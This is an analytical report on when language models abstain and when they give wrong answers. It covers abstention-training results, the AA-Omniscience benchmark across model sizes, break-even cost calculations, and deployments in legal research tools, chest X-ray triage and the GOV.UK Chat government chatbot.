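Zhang and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the inventors of R-Tuning or UCPO might have got better results. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the differences, because the automatic grader agreed with human graders on 273 of 300 replies, and nearly all the disagreements were right answers that it had failed to credit.

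### Why trained models settle at one answer rate

Unlike a filter, a model trained to abstain has its answer rate built in. In principle, the reward for abstaining should control that rate. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *a*, answering is better when the probability of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Raising *a* from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore raise the model's threshold from 25% to 75% and lower its answer rate.

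Zhang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models with the reward for abstaining, *a*, set to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of nine cases, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, it was 74%, 73% and 73%. In the ninth case, Llama-3.1-8B on the PopQA question set, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as *a* increased, when it should have fallen.

These narrow ranges do not seem to be a reasonable response to the incentives. With *a* at 0.5, a model that followed its incentives would get less than 25% of its answers wrong, but the average was 28%, and Qwen2.5-7B got 38% wrong on Natural Questions. The ranges could be reasonable if each model were nearly certain to be right or wrong on every question, because the threshold would then make little difference.

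In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything when *a* was −1, which made abstaining as bad as being wrong. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, even though a 5% chance of being right should have been enough to justify an answer. Raising the reward further made little difference.

The range is narrow partly because reinforcement learning compares replies to the same question only with each other. If all the sampled replies are abstentions, they get the same score, so nothing pushes the model back towards answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), whose analysis Zhang and colleagues cite, attribute the narrow range to the loss of this reward signal. They say that a second signal, which normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour, also disappears.

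The opposite problem arises if all the sampled replies are answers. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where t is a confidence threshold given in the prompt. Raising t lowers the reward for every answer by the same amount, so the differences between answers don't change. The threshold therefore affects training only if the sampled replies include both answers and abstentions.

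Training made Qwen3-14B more cautious. Averaged over prompts with thresholds of 65% and 85%, the original model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. After the best of four training recipes, it answered 28% and got 22% of those wrong. But raising the threshold in the prompt from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions the trained model answered by only 2 percentage points. The reduction was about the same for another model trained with a reward that ignored the stated threshold.

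The trained models also scored no better than the original model with a calibrated P(True) filter. On Natural Questions, all four recipes did worse than always abstaining. Terven and colleagues used only 504 training questions, and results differed between repeated runs, so longer training might work better.

Reinforced Hesitation produced a range of answer rates, from almost 100% at L = 0 to 60% at L = 10. But each rate required training a separate model, and the method has been shown to work only on one small model and one kind of puzzle.

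A developer can add a filter to a model trained to abstain, but this can only reduce coverage further, because the filter has no answer to release when the model replies "I don't know".

### How a model comes to answer or abstain

If a filter can find signs of uncertainty in a model that was not trained to abstain, why does the model answer anyway? Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared answerable questions with questions that have no definite answer and questions whose accompanying text lacks the necessary information. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their findings may not apply to factual errors such as getting someone's birthday wrong.

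Just before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible next token. Nguyen and colleagues take the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtract the highest score among those that would begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure". If the difference is positive, the model is likely to answer. This method correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

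The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did detect that something was missing. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of these questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen-3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma-3 4B.

Each layer of a language model contains components that add to or subtract from these scores. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one. They tuned the gates to favour answers on answerable questions and abstentions on the rest, while also pushing every gate first to open and then to close. The components whose gates resisted that push made up a median of 5.2% of the total.

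Components that make an answer more likely were more concentrated in the earlier layers, and those that make abstaining more likely came later. By then, the bias towards answering was often too strong for the later components to reverse.

Strengthening the late components mostly made the models abstain more often, whether or not a question was answerable. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified these components up to threefold, the models attempted a third fewer unanswerable questions, but needless abstentions rose from 32% to 42% of answerable questions. Even with thousandfold amplification, the models attempted some unanswerable questions.

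Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide from each component's contribution whether a question was answerable. The share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. If the test contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, attempts at unanswerable ones fell by only about a sixth, and most of the improvement came from answering questions that the models would otherwise have declined needlessly.

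## Small and large models measured on the same questions

People who say a simple system can avoid falsehoods often have a small language model in mind. OpenAI gives the example of a model that knows no Māori, which may recognise its limits more easily than a model that knows some.

Suppose a model with some ability in Māori would get 40 of 100 questions in the language right. If it answers all of them, it makes 60 errors, and if it abstains on all of them, it loses 40 right answers. To do better, it has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model with no ability in Māori doesn't have to do this, because it can abstain on every question and lose almost no right answers.

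OpenAI says that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. For example, a model that answers 10% of questions about obscure villages correctly could give each answer a 10% probability of being right. It would be calibrated even if it couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it would abstain on all of these questions, which would avoid all the errors but also lose the 10% it had right.

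The argument shows only that a small model could abstain well. A small model's ignorance also rarely covers a whole subject the way it does in the Māori example. A model may know the capital of France but not the capital of Burkina Faso, so it can't decide whether to answer just by recognising the subject of a question. Artificial Analysis has run models of very different sizes on the same AA-Omniscience questions, so the results can be used to test the argument.

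### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A language-model agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Models must answer in their own words and from memory, without web search.

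A model that can search still needs some knowledge to decide what to search for. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, here meaning Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

The main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so a program that always abstained would score 0. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

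In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 without the "saturated" questions, presumably those that most models now get right. Most models score lower on the new version even though they haven't changed, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Scores had risen slightly in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) improved the grading of several tests, including this one.

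Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company uses the results in its Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A program that always abstained would get 5 of the index's 100 points for its low hallucination rate.

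### The model with a 1% hallucination rate

The closest match to the popular claim is MiniCPM5-1B, a model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB. It has 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas Elon Musk has said his company's Grok 4 has 3 trillion. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the version of MiniCPM5-1B that answers without reasoning first with the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 1%. That version still had the lowest rate in September, when the next model on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard had a rate of 12%.

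Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that the model declined the vast majority of the questions, with a hallucination rate of 1% and a net score of −1. The hallucination rate means that it gave about one wrong answer per hundred questions, and the net score means that wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about one per hundred, so it gave almost no right answers. Allowing for rounding, it got at most 1% of the questions right and between 0.5% and 1.5% wrong.

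MiniCPM5-1B therefore answered at most about 2.5% of the questions, not counting any partly correct answers, and at least three in five of those answers were wrong. It scored one point lower than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have. It gave between 30 and 90 false answers to the 6,000 questions, so it doesn't meet the strict sense of "never" either.

Abstaining still earned a much better score than similar models got. Artificial Analysis reports scores of −70 to −89 for other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 0.8B without reasoning scored lowest, at −89, so it must have got at least 89% of the questions wrong.

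A user on the Hugging Face page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* asked whether the 1% figure was a mistake and suggested that the model might be almost ideal for retrieving knowledge. The developers replied that many of the questions are beyond a model of this size, and that it can achieve a low hallucination rate by frequently declining to answer. They said the figure has to be read together with the answer rate and accuracy, which is why they had chosen not to advertise it.

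The model has some use for other purposes. In May, it had the highest Intelligence Index of any open model with up to 1 billion parameters, at 17.9 against 10.5 for the next best. But AA-Omniscience is one of the tests in the index, so some of that lead may have come from abstaining.

By November 2026, Artificial Analysis no longer listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, probably because it hasn't tested the model on the new questions. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* gives no current Intelligence Index score for either version of the model. The two models just behind it in September, at 12% and 13%, are also missing from the new top three, even though third place is now 14%. Removing easy questions is unlikely to have made MiniCPM5-1B start guessing, since it had declined to answer nearly every question.

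MiniCPM5-2B, OpenBMB's next small model, has 2.6 billion parameters and reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, which implies that it got about 20% wrong. It answered more often than the smaller model, giving at least 7 more right answers and about 19 more wrong ones per hundred questions. This fits OpenAI's argument, since a model with a little knowledge has to estimate when that knowledge is good enough to answer. MiniCPM5-2B did this poorly, and about 70% of its answers were wrong.

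It still looks careful compared with Qwen3.5 9B, which has more than three times as many parameters. Qwen3.5 9B got 16% right and had a net score of −53, so it must have got about 69% wrong.

### Most small models guess

MiniCPM5-1B is unusual for a small model. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues published accuracy and hallucination rates for more than 200 models and settings. Thirteen entries have names that give a size below 2 billion parameters. None got more than 7% of the questions right, so each would have scored far better by always abstaining. OpenAI's argument should apply most strongly to such models, because abstaining would have lost them few correct answers. But 11 of the 13 had hallucination rates above 65%, and seven were above 90%.

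The other two were Google's Gemma 3 270M, at 32%, and Qwen3.5 0.8B with reasoning, at 37%. Each got about 1% of the questions right and roughly a third wrong. The published figures don't show whether the models declined the rest or produced text that contained no answer, so the results may not reflect any ability to tell which questions they would get wrong.

The table compares models of different sizes from the same families, using the March figures. The percentages of wrong answers and the selective risk are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates. "Neither" includes abstentions and partly correct answers, both of which are excluded from the selective risk.

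| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Selective risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (small) | 17% | 22% | 61% | 55% | 26% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (medium) | 32% | 32% | 36% | 50% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (large) | 46% | 32% | 22% | 42% | 60% |
| GPT-5 nano | 16% | 41% | 43% | 72% | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22% | 33% | 45% | 60% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% | 80% |
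| Gemma 3 270M | 1% | 32% | 67% | 97% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8% | 91% | 1% | 92% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 78% | 9% | 86% | 90% |

The Claude models used reasoning, and the GPT-5 models were set to a medium amount of it.

In the Claude and GPT-5 families, the smaller models abstained much more often than the largest one, as one might expect from OpenAI's argument, so their hallucination rates were lower. But in all three families, the smaller the model, the more of its answers were wrong.

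Even with half of its answers discarded at random, Claude Opus 4.5 would have done better than Claude 4.5 Haiku. It would then have answered 39% of the questions, the same share as Haiku, with about 23 right and 16 wrong per hundred questions asked, compared with Haiku's 17 right and 22 wrong. Haiku's low hallucination rate is therefore a poor reason to prefer its answers, though the comparison doesn't show that Opus is better at recognising its limits, because Opus also knows more.

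In other families, size made little difference to how often the models guessed. Among the Qwen3.5 models with reasoning, accuracy rose from 13% for the 4-billion-parameter version to 31% for the 397-billion-parameter version. Both had high hallucination rates, 80% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

The same model's error rate can also vary widely with how much reasoning it is set to do. GPT-5 mini got 18% of the questions right and 72% wrong with minimal reasoning, 22% right and 33% wrong with medium reasoning, and 24% right and 41% wrong with high reasoning. Its size was the same each time, so a lack of parameters can't explain the 72% error rate.

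Training matters too. Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, got 17% right and 65% wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku with reasoning had almost the same accuracy and only a third as many errors. The older model doesn't reason, so the fairer comparison may be with Claude 4.5 Haiku without reasoning, which got 14% right and 21% wrong. It gave about 44 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the older model, and only 3 or 4 fewer right ones.

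When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested. Jackson and colleagues reported the rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. By the measures in the table, more than half of the model's answers were still wrong.

### A 0% that was probably missing data

The March 2026 leaderboard's summary put Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus at 0%, ahead of Claude 4.5 Haiku at 25%. If that were true, the two large models would have answered thousands of hard questions without getting one wrong.

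The 0% is almost certainly an error. Neither model appears in Jackson and colleagues' tables of accuracy and hallucination rates from the same day, so the website may have treated a missing value as zero. Four months earlier, the launch article had given Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 48%. Combined with its net score of 4.8, that rate implies the model got about 36% of the questions right and 31% wrong. By late April, both entries were gone from the summary, and Jackson and colleagues listed xAI's Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate, 17%.

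### Strong models that hold back

If a model had to know little to abstain well, models with low hallucination rates would also have low accuracy. That was still roughly the pattern in April 2026. Grok 4.20, which had a low hallucination rate, got at most about 32% of the questions right, because its net score was outside the top three, the lowest of which was 20. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 57% right.

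Google's models had already started to depart from the pattern. In March, Gemini 3 Pro got 56% right and 40% wrong. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55% right and 22% wrong. The new version made 18 fewer errors per hundred questions and lost less than one right answer. If the two versions stored the same facts, nearly every answer the newer one withheld would have been wrong.

OpenAI had lost more right answers in a similar change in 2024. Its August version of GPT-4o got 24% of these questions right and 45% wrong, while the November version got 20% right and 30% wrong. The November version still avoided about four errors for every right answer lost.

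By November 2026, it was much clearer that a model could combine high accuracy with few errors. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68%, the highest of any model, and a net score of 46, which imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together, these figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

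Artificial Analysis' summary doesn't give the accuracy of Gemini 4 Argon, the model with the lowest hallucination rate. Its net score wasn't among the top three, so it was no higher than 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. The table compares these models with the two from OpenBMB and gives ranges where rounding or missing figures make the exact values uncertain.

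| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Selective risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | original | at most 1% | about 1% | at least 97% | at least 60% | 1% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | original | 8% | 20% | 72% | 72% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | at most 49% | 2–4% | at least 49% | at least 4% | 4% |

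Gemini 4 Carbon is strong evidence that a model doesn't have to be ignorant to have a low hallucination rate. It correctly answered well over half of a set of questions from which Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest, and it got only one question in 20 wrong. It must have been able to distinguish many of the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, which OpenAI describes as the harder task.

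Answering fewer questions doesn't explain the result by itself. Randomly discarding Claude Fable 5.1's answers until only as many remained as Gemini 4 Carbon gave would leave about 48 right and 15 wrong per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had 59 right and 5 wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers per hundred questions than Claude Fable 5.1, and its caution may have led it to withhold some answers it could have given correctly. About one in 14 of the answers it did give was still wrong.

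Less is certain about Gemini 4 Argon. If it got 48% right, about 4% of its answers were wrong, which would make it more reliable than Gemini 4 Carbon when it answers. If it got only 10% right, about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The 10% figure seems unlikely for a model that a September headline from Artificial Analysis put level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. But the index averages many tests, so a high score doesn't show how many factual questions a model answers.

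### Whether caution carries over to other tests

A model that abstains often on one test may not do so on another. Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of the questions in the 2024 SimpleQA results, but on AA-Omniscience it gave a right or wrong answer to 82%. On both tests, about 79% of its answers were wrong. The tests may have used different instructions, which could explain some of the difference in how often it answered.

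Newer models were more consistent across benchmarks. Of the four large models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained most often and Gemini 3 Pro least. The same was true on AA-Omniscience, where Claude Opus 4.5 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 22% of questions, Grok 4 to 21%, GPT-5 to 11% and Gemini 3 Pro to 4%, all with reasoning. But Grok 4 abstained about five times as often there as on SimpleQA, assuming partly correct answers made up only a small part of its 21%.

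Both tests ask for facts that someone knows. Recognising that a question has no answer appears to be a different skill. Qwen3.5 9B was the best at this among the ten models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, and could often tell when a question or text was missing information. But it could not tell when it lacked the knowledge itself, and it gave wrong answers to about 70% of all questions on AA-Omniscience in March 2026.

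Gemma 3 4B was the worst of the ten models at recognising unanswerable questions, and it almost never abstained on AA-Omniscience.

Many everyday tasks depend less on memory. MiniCPM5-2B got only 8% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, but it scored 59% on a test in which models answer questions about long documents. For the long-document test, Artificial Analysis reports only the share of correct answers, so the score doesn't show how often the model invented an answer and how often it said it couldn't find one.

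In longer work, a model can't simply leave out the parts it is unsure of. In another Artificial Analysis test, models produce legal documents such as memos, which are checked against the source files. According to Artificial Analysis, a document gets credit only if it contains no material hallucination and a judge finds that it meets every requirement of the task. A model therefore loses as much credit for leaving out a required point as for making one up.

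## What unanswered questions cost the user

A user who gets "I don't know" avoids a falsehood but still has no answer. One way to weigh wrong answers against missing ones is to define a system's usefulness as the share of questions it answers correctly minus L times the share it answers wrongly, where L is the error penalty. The break-even penalty, at which two systems are equally useful, is the number of extra right answers given by the system that answers more often, divided by the number of extra wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than this break-even penalty, the system that abstains more often is the better choice.

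At the SimpleQA rates in OpenAI's post, the break-even L was 0.04 between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, and 0.85 between gpt-5-thinking-mini and always abstaining. The table gives the same calculation for two large models on AA-Omniscience, using Artificial Analysis' scores, with answers counted per hundred questions.

| Cautious choice | Bolder choice | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even L |
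|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.4 | 17.4 | 0.54 |
| Always abstaining | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 3.1 |
| Always abstaining | Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 13 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is better than Gemini 4 Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. The published scores are rounded, so the exact break-even ratio could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.60. Gemini 4 Carbon is better than no answers until a wrong answer does about 13 times as much harm as a right one does good.

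### When the answer is available elsewhere

These calculations treat an abstention as worth nothing, but the user can often search the web, ask a colleague or phone someone. Let *s* be the value of the time and effort this takes, as a fraction of the right answer's value, and assume that the other source is always right. A user who goes straight to that source gets a net value of 1 − *s*.

If the user tries the system first, a right answer saves them *s*. A wrong answer costs them L, and if they believe it, they also miss the right answer they would have found elsewhere, which was worth 1 − *s*. After an abstention, they go to the other source anyway and have lost only *d*, the effort of asking the system. With coverage *c* and selective risk *r*, the average gain per question from trying the system first is:

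gain = *c* × [*s* − *r* × (1 + L)] − *d*

If the part in square brackets is negative, the system does more harm than good, however many questions it answers. Selective risk therefore has to be below *s*/(1 + L). When L is 1 and using the other source takes away a tenth of the answer's value, less than 5% of the system's answers can be wrong. For the same reason, the confidence threshold in Chow's rule rises from 50% to 95%, since a system should rarely guess when the user can easily find the answer elsewhere.

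For example, suppose L is 1 and *s* is 0.3. On questions as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon would gain the user about 0.10 per question, not counting the cost of asking. Claude Fable 5.1 would leave them about 0.17 worse off per question, so they would do better to go straight to the other source. With no other source, both models would be worth using.

The other source can also be a program. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answer few questions correctly but have low hallucination rates, may suit systems that send questions to search engines and other tools. But Claude 4.5 Haiku's scores at the launch of AA-Omniscience imply that about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong. Even if errors did no harm (L = 0), using its answers would be better than searching only if a search cost more than about 58% of what a correct answer was worth.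 On questions this hard, it should send nearly all of them to another tool.

Users can also check a system's answers, but this takes time. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to find an answer from scratch and two minutes to check one, and 10% of the system's answers are wrong. Checking every answer and replacing the wrong ones takes three minutes on average, which saves seven. If a proper check requires all the reading needed to find the answer from scratch, the average rises to 11 minutes, one minute longer than working without the system.

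A system that could never be wrong would save the user the full ten minutes. If it is wrong once in a thousand answers and an error would be serious enough, the user may still have to check all thousand, because they can't tell which one is wrong.

These calculations use a single L for every question, although a wrong drug dose does far more harm than the wrong name for a goalscorer. They also use a single *s*, although the obscure questions a system is likely to abstain on also tend to take longest to answer by other means. A value of *s* based on the average search is therefore probably too low for the questions left unanswered.

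L overstates the harm of errors that the user notices. Someone who asks who voiced Darth Vader and gets a list of films loses only a few seconds, much as they would after an abstention. Partial answers are harder to score. Artificial Analysis' net score gives them 0 points, the same as an abstention, though a rounded figure is often all the user needs. Other partial answers mislead the user by leaving out the one condition that matters.

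### Legal research tools

Legal research looks like a good use for a system that abstains, because lawyers can look up cases themselves when the system doesn't answer, and courts have punished some who cited cases a chatbot invented. In 2023 the legal technology company Casetext promised that its assistant would either answer from reliable sources or not answer.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after it was tested, so the results describe the products as they were then.

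All three tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages in a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The researchers asked each tool 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, gave an irrelevant reply or gave no source for its main claims. The table's last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the incomplete answers.

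| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI left by far the most questions without a complete answer, but it was no more reliable when it did answer. Magesh and colleagues attribute its low coverage to the documents it searches, which are limited to articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. The other two tools also search cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI often failed to answer because it had no relevant material, rather than because it detected that an answer was likely to be wrong.

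The last column slightly overstates the risk, because some incomplete answers were correct and lacked only a citation. Small differences are also unreliable, because two graders agreed on only 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

Many of the errors were hard to notice. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case by another judge. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and this citation technically met that promise because it linked to a real case, but it didn't help the lawyer.

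A lawyer who checks every answer from Lexis+ AI can still save time if checking takes less than about 79% as long as researching the question from scratch. For Ask Practical Law AI, the limit is about 53%. Westlaw's answers take longest to check because they average 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes the text first and then removes citations to cases that are no longer good law. If so, lawyers get no citation for the claims that most need checking.

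### Chest X-rays reported without a radiologist

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has a much narrower task. It examines chest X-rays and issues reports only for those it classifies as normal with very high confidence. A radiologist reads the rest. Its coverage is the share of X-rays it reports as normal, and its selective risk is the share of those reports that miss an abnormality.

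*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of ChestLink on films from Danish hospitals. A British team later compared ChestLink's output with clinicians' reports, according to *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, AuntMinnie's preview of a conference talk. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of this kind of software, including the Danish one. The table gives the results for ChestLink and for the systems in two of the largest studies in the review.

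| Study | Films | Reported as normal | Wrongly reported as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Denmark | 1,529 | 130 (8.5%) | 10 (7.7% of those) |
| ChestLink, UK | 82,761 | 9,821 (12%) | 426 (4.3%) |
| Russian screening study | 575,549 | 315,491 (55%) | 290 (0.09%) |
| Indian study | 1,012,851 | 1,010,825 (99.8%) | 1,011 (0.1%) |

In Denmark, ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The ten it missed made up one in 13 of the films it reported as normal. Some of the ten may have shown nothing harmful, because the study counted even chronic changes and variations in anatomy as abnormal.

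The British team judged only 15 of its 426 disagreements to be clinically significant. ChestLink therefore missed one significant finding that a clinician had reported for every 655 films it took off the radiologists' list. Using it is worthwhile if the time radiologists save on 655 films does more good than that one finding would have. (AuntMinnie's account doesn't make clear whether the 9,821 films include the 426, but coverage is about 12% either way.)

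The Indian study shows how a low selective risk can mislead. Its system missed a third of the abnormal films, but only 0.3% of all the films were abnormal. A program that called every film normal would have had a selective risk of 0.3%. When dangerous cases are rare, a buyer needs to know what share of them the system catches as well as how often its answers are wrong.

The Russian figures may be too good to be accurate. They imply that the system never raised a false alarm and that 45% of people in a screening programme had abnormal films, whereas Vasilev and colleagues give 1% to 20% as the usual range for chest films. Vasilev and colleagues also calculated some of the counts in their review from other published figures. The Russian study was one of only two, out of 11, that tested software on films as they came in.

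Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, more than it automated in either evaluation. The share depends on who gets X-rayed. ChestLink correctly identified 11.6% of films from Danish outpatients as normal, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). Healthy people at routine check-ups should have a higher share of normal films. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for such check-ups and can send healthy patients home quickly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

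Higher coverage also means more missed findings. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* reports 2024 results for one tool at three thresholds. At the strictest, the tool identified 24.5% of unremarkable films and missed 0.1% of remarkable ones. At the next, it identified 47.1% and missed 1%. The loosest threshold raised coverage only to 52.7% but doubled the misses to 2%. Plesner noted that the software's mistakes were potentially more serious on average than radiologists', probably because radiologists consider the patient's situation.

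British hospitals can't yet use such software without a radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that the law requires a human to sign off every report. They also point out that a normal X-ray may not settle what to do next, since a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan. In a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

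*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a compromise that a clinic in Singapore has used since January 2025 with a different tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR. If the software classes a film as normal, the patient's doctor can act on it straight away, but a radiologist still reports on it by the next day. Films classed as abnormal get a radiologist's report the same day. Patients with normal films get faster decisions, and a radiologist should catch any missed finding within a day, but the radiologists have just as many films to read.

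### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened it to users of the GOV.UK app in March 2026 and launched it officially in May. It uses retrieval-augmented generation with a commercial Anthropic language model, and draws only on guidance published on the government's website.

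GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes several points at which the system can withhold all or part of an answer. A filter blocks inappropriate questions, and a router classifies each message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer. Another filter checks the model's reply. If the website contains only part of the answer, the chatbot gives that part and directs the user to the most relevant guidance. GDS considers a partial answer, or none, better than a misleading one.

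The chatbot also declines some tasks that the underlying model could attempt. It doesn't translate, for example, because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*.

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope and that 90% of its answers were accurate. If both figures describe the same questions, it answered about 79% accurately and 9% inaccurately, and left 12% unanswered. It answered a smaller share of all the questions people typed, because some were out of scope. In the earliest tests, accuracy was 76%.

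Some of the unanswered questions were within the chatbot's scope but ambiguously worded, so GDS let it ask users what they meant. This is less trouble for the user than an abstention if one more message gets them an answer.

Not all of the 10% of answers that fell short were false. GDS's assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and they often marked answers down for covering only part of the question. But an omission can do as much harm as a false statement. When the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the chatbot in May 2026, it described a pension of £33,000 and asked whether a winter fuel payment had to be repaid. The chatbot answered "No", which is right only if the person's total income is below £35,000. The reply mentioned that condition further down and left the user to check it.

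Other answers were wrong. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, though such a gift can be taxable. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that when Dan Neidle, a tax expert, asked whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare, the chatbot replied that the scheme had no upper income limit. In fact, people lose the benefit at £100,000.

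LITRG found lower accuracy than GDS but asked far fewer questions, all on tax. Neither set of examples gives a reliable error rate, but both show that restricting a model to approved documents doesn't stop it from giving confident, false answers about what those documents mean for a particular person.

How much this matters depends on the question. If one answer in ten were wrong, and a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, the harm would cancel the benefit, even for people with nowhere else to ask. A mistaken tax bill could easily be that costly. GDS and LITRG therefore tell users to check answers against the linked guidance. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, so getting one and checking it may still be quicker than searching more than 80,000 pages.

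People may not check answers, though. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users in the first trial dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A reputation for caution can make the remaining errors more harmful.

### Narrow questions and someone to take over

In all three settings, people did the work before the software arrived, so they can answer the questions it doesn't. An error could mean a missed cancer, a court penalty or an unexpected tax bill, so a slower human answer is worth waiting for. Strict limits are easier to set for narrower tasks. ChestLink answers one question and can give only one answer, whereas the legal tools have to interpret any question a lawyer types.

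The effort of asking also differs between systems. Hospital software can process every film automatically, so *d* in the formula is close to zero, and ChestLink can save time even though it reports only about one film in ten. A chatbot that answered one question in ten would soon lose its users, because they would have to type nine unanswered questions for every answer they got.

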